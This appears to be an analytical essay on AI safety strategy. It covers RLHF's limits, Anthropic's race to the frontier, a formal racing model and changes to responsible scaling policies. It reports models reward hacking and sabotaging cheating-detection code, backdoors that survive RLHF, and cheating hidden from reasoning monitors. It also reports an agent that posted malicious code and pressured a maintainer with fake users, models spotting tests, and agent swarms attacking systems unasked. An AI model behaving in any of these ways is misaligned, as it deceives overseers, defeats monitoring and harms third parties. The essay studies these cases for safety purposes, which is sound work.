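Flattery shows up in conversation, where many people can see it. Companies now also use models as agents, which write code and operate other software with little supervision. Agents can get a high score without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, an agent might make a test program stop and report success before it has tested anything.

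*From shortcuts to sabotage* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also started to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with people who had malicious plans. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

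The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an older experiment with a similar result. Researchers built a model that misbehaved whenever a certain trigger appeared in its prompt, and RLHF combined with other standard methods failed to remove the behaviour.

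In both experiments, the researchers created the problem themselves and RLHF failed to solve it. That alone shows only that RLHF did too little. It would cause harm if a company saw the good chat results and gave the agent more freedom than it would have given one without RLHF. Anthropic also found that more varied RLHF safety training was effective, which suggests that much of the problem came from training on too narrow a range of situations.

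Kutasov and colleagues give another reason not to treat hidden misbehaviour as inevitable. Training Claude on near-copies of a test had improved its behaviour only on that test. But when they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the human had to make the hard choice in training and the AI had to make it in the test.

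Some alignment training therefore carries over to situations it never covered. This is plausibly because advising someone requires a model to work out why an action would be wrong, whereas training on near-copies of a test can teach it just to recognise the test. RLHF can in principle use either kind of material, so the results for narrow chat training don't settle what broader training would do.

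### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can teach a model to hide its behaviour without using any human ratings. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of trouble, but it was never a complete record. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models that learned to exploit errors in a scoring system nearly every time but, in most of the tests, mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

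In October 2026 Google described an accident that made this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Those figures come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

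During the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, while words about cheating became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of cheats also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made the model mention cheating less.

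A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

Google's penalty acted on text that developers use to find out how a model reached its answer, whereas RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like. But in both cases, training can change what a supervisor sees without changing what the model does. Google now cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Some researchers worry that training against interpretability tools would have the same effect.

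Companies may not know how easily a model could hide its reasoning. Cheng noted that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

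Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" because training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help people.

Christiano's main example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake users to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Critics of RLHF predict this kind of gap between what a model says and does, but nobody has shown that RLHF caused it here.

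Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but more often said they were being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. The lower attack rate could therefore mean that the newer models are safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

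The warning is mostly consistent with Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF. He wrote that simple versions would run into difficulties and might prove unworkable, because people are bad at judging the consequences of an AI's actions and a system might turn against them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He defended RLHF as a first step towards better methods, so calling it temporary in 2026 does not contradict that position.

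In 2023, Christiano expected that researchers could make progress for a long time before they had to solve the most confusing problems, but he now thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

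Much of RLHF's expected benefit was that it would lead to deeper solutions, and Christiano doesn't think any of them is ready. The delay makes that benefit smaller, but it doesn't show that RLHF did harm. To show that, a critic would have to argue that researchers would be better prepared if they had never used RLHF.

### What companies would have used instead

Companies never had a method that makes models perfectly honest, so critics can always find faults in RLHF by comparing it with one. Companies could have sold models with very little safety training, but those would have been worse in some obvious ways. GPT-3, for instance, made things up more often than InstructGPT.

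A more realistic alternative is to train models only to imitate good answers. Christiano doubts that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation when two models are equally useful, although he calls the question complicated. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, the imitation-only versions were about as accurate as the RLHF versions and people found them easier to check, so imitation had the advantage on those tasks. It might not keep that advantage on tasks where RLHF improves the answers.

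Companies can also replace human raters with an AI that follows written principles. Dung and Mai note that this can cover more material and harder tasks. But the AI rater may have started out as a copy of the model it is rating, and could share its blind spots. Automatic tests of whether a program works don't rely on human judgement, but models learned to cheat on this kind of test in Anthropic's experiment.

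Christiano has since added that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour compared with the training it would otherwise have had. If so, RLHF does less good and less harm than its supporters and critics suggest. Researchers may soon be able to measure this better with a method from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which calculates how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The method could show how much of a model's flattery comes from training for human approval.

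Most developers now treat RLHF as one of several safeguards, so its value depends partly on whether the others fail at the same time. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in 10 cases if they always coincide, which means nine of the safeguards add nothing. OpenAI's training and its user trial in April 2025 both depended on what users liked, so they were likely to fail together. The expert testers, who used their own judgement, noticed that something was wrong.

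## Anthropic: the safety lab and the charge of racing

In early 2021 seven people moved from OpenAI to a new company, Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had managed the early work on RLHF, and his sister Daniela. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela described the company as a "focused research bet" on training large language models and doing safety research on them. Dario said they had been making the same bet inside OpenAI, and wanted an organisation that made all its decisions with the bet in mind.

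Many people who worried about AI gave the new company money or went to work there. Others objected that its founders, who feared dangerous AI, were about to build more of it and compete with the company they had just left.

### Why a safety company would build powerful models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the founders' argument that safety research needs *frontier* models, the most capable that exist, because some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, which turned out to need far larger models than Christiano had expected. Anthropic added that if powerful models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

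Dario Amodei gave an example of an ability that researchers would not foresee if they studied only small models. As models grow, they get smoothly better at predicting text, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. A model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion succeeded 70 or 80 percent of the time.

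This is a good argument for working on large models, but a weaker one for having the best model. Wen and colleagues used two small open models to show that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people, and Kutasov and colleagues ran some of their most encouraging experiments on older versions of Claude. Anthropic says that renting access to somebody else's model isn't enough, since researchers who study a model's internal workings need to develop it themselves, but a company can develop its own models and still be a year behind the best ones.

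The founders also hoped to influence other companies. Dario Amodei said in the interview that Anthropic should set a good example and encourage others to do the same, so that the field would develop "positive norms". He later called this a "race to the top".

Anthropic presented its plan as useful however hard AI safety turned out to be. If safety was easy, the company would help spread the benefits of AI. If it was hard but possible, the company would find and share safe ways to train powerful systems. If it was impossible, the company would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop. This claim of robustness covered only the difficulty of the technical problem. The plan could fail in all three cases if other companies responded to Anthropic by moving faster.

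Anthropic wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic publicly promised less than many of its supporters remember. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations', and shouldn't stir up excitement about the latest advances. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

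Anthropic could cite some evidence of restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In private, some people got a stronger impression. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of Anthropic's first investors, believed the company had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked with Amodei at length in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to move first.

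Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, said that when he tried to work out Anthropic's strategy before he joined, he never concluded that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. Other employees later said that holding back might have been a general aim for a while but was never an explicit commitment.

Anthropic told new investors something different. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a pitch document in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best of the day. In the document, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Branwen pointed out that this does not strictly contradict what Amodei had said, because a company could keep its best model to itself and still be too far ahead for newcomers. Another commenter doubted that investors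 would pay billions for a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

### The dispute over Claude 3

The question became urgent in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 model family and said that it "sets new industry benchmarks". In the same announcement, the company described being at the frontier as "the most effective way to steer" AI toward good outcomes. Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted only to be reasonably close to the frontier.

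Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier was less clear. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the release a very big deal because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4's release. But the scores were Anthropic's own, and its main table compared Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, with the original GPT-4. Anthropic noted in a footnote that the newer GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. One reader who compiled the numbers found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every test both models had taken. Another reader gave the two models 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3.

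Benchmarks also did not settle whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier. One commenter first wrote that it did not do so substantially, but after using it for a full day of work, found it noticeably better at programming and mathematics and decided that it advanced the frontier "at least a little".

The release was therefore at most a small step past the competition. The complaint about honesty is stronger than the complaint about speed. No public document contained a promise never to overtake rivals, so the charge that Anthropic broke one is wrong. But at least two well-informed people had understood Amodei to mean roughly that Anthropic wouldn't overtake them, and Anthropic did not announce that its approach had changed. Hubinger explained in the comments that the strategy was now to expand as far as the company's own scaling policy allowed, which some supporters hadn't realised even after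 reading the policy.

### Ellen's critique

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme for safety researchers, argued in a 2025 post that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" since before the company existed. Ellen warned readers that the post was a one-sided case against the company.

The first part of the case concerns OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book Ellen quotes at length, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips at once, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. In January 2020, a group that included most of Anthropic's future founders published the *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how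 much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thinks that anyone who wanted time for safety research should not have published them.

Ellen also disputes the group's reasons. The group argued that somebody else would soon have done the same. Hao's account suggests otherwise. Even after GPT-3, Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model, and they changed their minds only after ChatGPT. The group also argued that OpenAI would use its lead to make the models safe before releasing them, but OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3. Finally, the group wanted to avoid an overhang of unused chips. Ellen replies that buying chips makes manufacturers produce more of them.

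These are serious criticisms of the founders' judgement, but they don't show that founding Anthropic was a mistake. GPT-3 already existed by 2021, and OpenAI would have kept it whether or not its makers left. Ellen also acknowledges that the founders did not build GPT-3 alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were keen on it too.

The second part of the case is about Anthropic itself. Ellen lists products that could do things ChatGPT could not, such as a 2023 version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once and an October 2024 version that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but adds that "less reckless is still reckless". An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 answered that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, though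 he did not go through them one by one, and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company.

Better evidence that Anthropic sped up its rivals comes from a 2023 Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel. They reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that in November OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. The result was ChatGPT. If the rumours influenced that decision, Anthropic helped to start the race merely by having a chatbot, even one it was withholding. Anthropic would then be responsible for some of any speed-up from ChatGPT, though probably not much, since OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-4.

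Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, replied to a different accusation, that safety-minded donors had made the company possible. He said the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but had wanted investors who cared less about profit. He had hesitated at the time, partly because investing would signal approval, and Wei Dai had turned down the same opportunity for that reason. Tallinn still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. If he is right, the investors had little effect on how fast Anthropic grew, though whether the founders should have started it is a separate question.

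Another commenter defended the founders by arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, people who worry less will build it instead. The commenter thought this effect would outweigh any delay, and asked how much time the world would have to gain to make refusing worthwhile. The answer depends on whether careful people stay careful once they run a company that must compete.

### A model of the race

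Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed ability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds losing.

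Suppose that every team knows the others' abilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e

The leader can therefore set its safety level at Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, the runner-up will skimp on safety and win.

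For example, suppose two teams have abilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and their enmity, e, is 0.5, so losing to a safe rival is half as good as winning. The table shows what happens when a third team with the same enmity joins them.

| Newcomer's ability | Gap between the top two | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
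| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

A newcomer too weak to threaten anyone makes no difference. One just behind or just ahead of the old leader makes disaster much more likely, while one far ahead can be completely safe without losing its lead. Most newcomers will not be far ahead. If each team's ability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a quarter with three.

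Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found an exception. Extra teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners.

A newcomer with an ability of 0.8 does no damage if its enmity is 0.125 or less. It then minds losing so little that it won't cut corners to overtake, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. However, the leader has to know that the newcomer's enmity is this low. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its leaders, which is a poor basis for that kind of trust.

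In this model, a cautious newcomer can also reduce the risk by replacing a careless leader, but only if the newcomer's own lead is wide enough. Suppose the team with an ability of 0.9 doesn't take the danger seriously and chooses a safety level of 0.3, although its lead allows 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. A careful team that joins with an ability of 1.3 has the same lead of 0.4 and uses all of it for safety, which lowers the chance to 20 percent. But if the careful team joins with an ability of only 1.0, its lead allows a safety level of at most 0.2, and the chance rises to at least 80 percent.

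The model leaves out much of what Anthropic's defenders care about. Its teams can't publish a safety technique that makes caution easier for everyone, and no government can make them all slow down. It also assumes that the race ends with one winner, whereas AI companies have released hundreds of models without any company winning permanently. Its main lesson for Anthropic is that good intentions are not enough, because the size of a company's lead limits how cautious it can be.

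### Anthropic in the lead

By late 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders of the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the race model, how careful Anthropic can be depends on how far ahead it is.

Anthropic has also grown from a research venture into a large business. Amazon has invested $8 billion in it, and in 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million US defence contract. Slowing down will be expensive for a company with investors and customers of that size.

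Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face's. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

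Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. He also called for democratic countries to limit the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek an agreement with China. In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, including a mandatory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

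He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, and studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

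This helps to defend Anthropic's early years. In the break-even calculation, each lost day added little risk in 2021 but adds a lot in 2026, so any days lost because of the company at the start did little harm. By the same reasoning, speeding up AI does much more harm now, just as Anthropic has reached the front. Amodei acknowledges the problem, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

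Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" in the proposal "functions like a moat", meaning that it protects the companies already in the lead. A slowdown that kept everyone in the same order would suit the leader, and Amodei says that developers would keep their commercial advantage if the slowdown were coordinated. However, a slowdown could make the world safer even if its supporters also profit from it. The motive matters more for predicting whether Anthropic would accept rules that hurt it more than its rivals.

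### Benefits and added competition

Anthropic's most visible benefit is its safety research. For instance, its researchers published what they learned about the limits of narrow safety training, which competitors can use. Some of this work required access to a leading company's real training process, which outsiders rarely have. But the founders were already doing safety research at OpenAI and might have continued there or somewhere else. The company deserves credit for the research that would not have been published without it, and nobody has estimated how much that is.

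Amodei puts more weight on the race to the top, which he illustrates with hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The other companies would then be responding to a preference that job-seekers don't really have.

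OpenAI and Google DeepMind published scaling policies after Anthropic did, so competitors have copied at least one of its major practices. Working with the evaluators, which Anthropic had begun by November, may become another. According to Amodei, a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's competitors follow it toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. If the best practices in the industry are still nowhere near good enough, as he believes, this is a bad trade. He also notes that Anthropic could lead competitors toward better safety practices while in second place on AI capabilities. Amodei agrees that this "race to the top" would still work from second place, but less powerfully.

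Founding the company and taking the lead are therefore separate decisions, and one could reduce risk while the other increases it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company slightly behind the frontier removes 0.8 percentage points of risk through its research and example, but brings dangerous AI forward by 20 days. Taking the lead raises the benefit to 1 point but brings dangerous AI forward by 60 days instead of 20. If each lost day adds 0.01 points of risk, founding the company reduces risk by a net 0.6 points, and taking the lead shrinks that reduction to 0.4. Most arguments for Anthropic's founding, including the need to study large models, support founding the company much better than they support taking the lead.

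Anthropic's influence on policy has been mixed. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Legislators made most of the changes it asked for, and Amodei then wrote the governor a cautiously favourable letter that did not formally support the bill. The governor vetoed it. Critics say that Anthropic weakened a good law and then did little to save it. But most large AI companies were more hostile to the bill, and some of its supporters considered the letter one of the best things to happen to their effort.

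The company has since asked for stricter rules. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but he wanted those laws to require little beyond transparency. By November 2026 he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes the passages where Amodei says this and strongly agrees with them.

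His company's leading position probably made his call for a slowdown more influential. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies backed it within days. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in a 2023 open letter, but none followed. The comparison is imperfect because rivals had other reasons to worry by 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents. Backing the call also didn't require them to give anything up until a law passed.

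On the reversal scale, the case reaches grade 2. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and he says the field is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. Together, these statements amount to conceding a real harm, which Christiano never did for RLHF. It does not reach grade 3, because Anthropic has neither given up its lead nor stopped competing for it. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy as a whole.

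### What evidence would separate the two readings

Anthropic's defenders and critics make different predictions about how its rivals behave, and company records could test them. If Anthropic mostly sped up the race, internal messages at OpenAI and Google should show managers moving up release dates or raising budgets because of Claude. The reported rush to launch ChatGPT is one such case. If those companies mostly followed their own schedules, Anthropic took customers from them without making AI advance much faster.

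Researchers could also use records to test whether the race to the top is real. They could list the safety practices Anthropic adopted first and check how soon competitors followed. They would need to compare these with similar practices Anthropic did not adopt, because companies may take up some measures anyway after an accident or a new law. Hiring managers at other companies could say whether candidates' comments changed any decisions.

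The argument that safety research needs the best models is easier to test. Independent researchers could try to replicate Anthropic's most important findings using models that are a year old. If most of the findings replicate, a company slightly behind the frontier could have made them, and influence would be the only remaining argument for leading.

Anthropic could provide some evidence on its own by following its proposed 60-to-90-day wait before any law requires it, at a time when a competitor is about to catch up. If rivals then adopted the same wait, that would be strong evidence for the race to the top. If they used the time to overtake Anthropic, it would learn how much its example influences rivals when it has no lead. If Anthropic decided that waiting was too risky, its critics would have good reason to say that it behaves like any other company in the race.

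## Responsible scaling policies: from compromise to withdrawn pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to halt the training and release of new models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, even if it had to stop alone. Supporters of such responsible scaling policies (RSPs) hoped they would lead to laws, while critics feared they would replace them. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, a change led by Holden Karnofsky, who had been one of the idea's main promoters.

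### Levels, safeguards and a pause

Anthropic built the policy from "if-then" commitments. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) specified which safeguards a model would need if it had certain dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need the ASL-3 safeguards. These protect against misuse by customers and theft of the model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

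Suppose tests in March show that a new model has reached this level, but the filters and security won't be ready until September. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have to hold the model back for six months, and might also have to stop training anything stronger. The delay would give everyone in the company a reason to finish the safeguards early.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what such models would require. It suspected that no single company could implement some of the later safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

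Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls wanting RSPs to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. But Anthropic's first policy committed the company, in large bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

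### The argument over "robustly good"

In October 2023 Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if such AI arrived soon. However, he doubted that a large coalition would support such a pause, and he worried about half-measures. For instance, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to buy chips and improve their algorithms, and progress could be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended.

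He saw RSPs as a way around this. People who thought the dangers were far-fetched, or who cared most about America's lead over other countries, would not agree to stop now, but they might if tests showed that a model was dangerous. In one heading, he therefore called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his, adding in brackets that they had some risks he thought manageable.

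The main risk he admitted was that governments might see RSPs as enough, and either not regulate or turn the companies' rules into law. He considered this risk fairly low. If the public wanted strict laws, he expected politicians to treat company policies as a minimum. If it didn't, he thought conditional pauses would be much better than nothing. He also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

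Karnofsky disclosed at the top of the post that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader asked how much this had influenced his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause.

Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, objected to the word "robustly", commenting that the strong pushback against RSPs had already shown it to be wrong. Another commenter, Malo, thought Karnofsky had meant a compromise with people less worried than he was, and Karnofsky confirmed this. Campos replied that a compromise means little if it leaves out everyone on one side. By that standard, he argued, he could call a worldwide limit on computing power a robustly good compromise with everyone who disagreed with him, as long as he counted only people more pessimistic than himself.

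Campos had a point, although Malo called it nitpicking. METR had recommended RSPs to people with both high and low estimates of risk, but Karnofsky's clarification covered only people with lower estimates than his own. Many people with higher estimates were objecting.

Campos set out his full case in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), where he expected the framework to be "negative by default". He wanted companies to start from the risk-management methods that other industries use. He also thought the name would mislead politicians. If a company can't rule out a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, he argued, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* also objected to the name and preferred "Scaling Policies", which leaves open whether a given policy is responsible.

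Defenders often answered that the first version was only a start and would get stricter. Campos asked for an example of an industry where that had happened within five years. He could think of aviation, but that took decades and many crashes.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the main defence of RSPs. He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy, and he saw RSPs as a concrete proposal and a necessary first step. When a commenter called Akash complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that Akash could not have read it. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements alone would force a pause. Oliver Habryka doubted this and set up a prediction market on it.

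### How the escape clause grew

A company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. METR had suggested that companies reserve the right to continue in that case, provided they told their staff, their board and the government that what they were doing was no longer safe. Anthropic included a narrow exception of this kind in 2023 and widened it a year later.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | What it allowed if rivals were less careful |
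|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if safeguards fell behind | Looser limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | Weaker safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

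Anthropic described the second version as "more flexible and nuanced" in *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, and stressed that it was keeping its commitment on safeguards. But the wider clause made that commitment depend on what other companies did. If Anthropic used the clause, it had to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

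Anthropic revised the policy twice more in the spring of 2025 and then replaced much of it on February 24, 2026. As GovAI explains, Anthropic previously started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but stopped promising those for more dangerous models, including security good enough to keep a hostile government from stealing the weights.

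In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals that it will publicly grade itself on. It calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic has also rewritten the thresholds. The old policy required extra precautions once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed it again. Models now cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has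 plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the annual gain. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it about 81 times more effective.

Such revisions may well be improvements, but they also show how hard it is for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold it can redefine.

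### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to the world depends on what all AI developers do. If one stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

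Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and its two rivals add 3 points each, for a total of 7. The careful company then pauses, and its customers, staff and investors move to the rivals. The pause raises the total risk to 7.2 points if these extra resources increase each rival's contribution to 3.6, but lowers it to 6.8 if they increase each contribution only to 3.4. Whether a pause reduces risk therefore depends on how much rivals gain from it, and Anthropic gave no estimate of that.

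Anthropic had also rejected this kind of reasoning in its first policy. As the commenter aysja pointed out, it wrote there that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous as well. Calculating total risk does not rebut this argument, which is about responsibility.

Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required security that he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Leaders at the company thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he saw the pressure distorting its work every day.

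A simple model shows why a harsh penalty can make a warning system less reliable. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs the company D, and that staying silent costs it L if the model later turns out to have crossed. If p is the chance that the model has crossed, a company that cares only about its own costs will declare when

p > D / L

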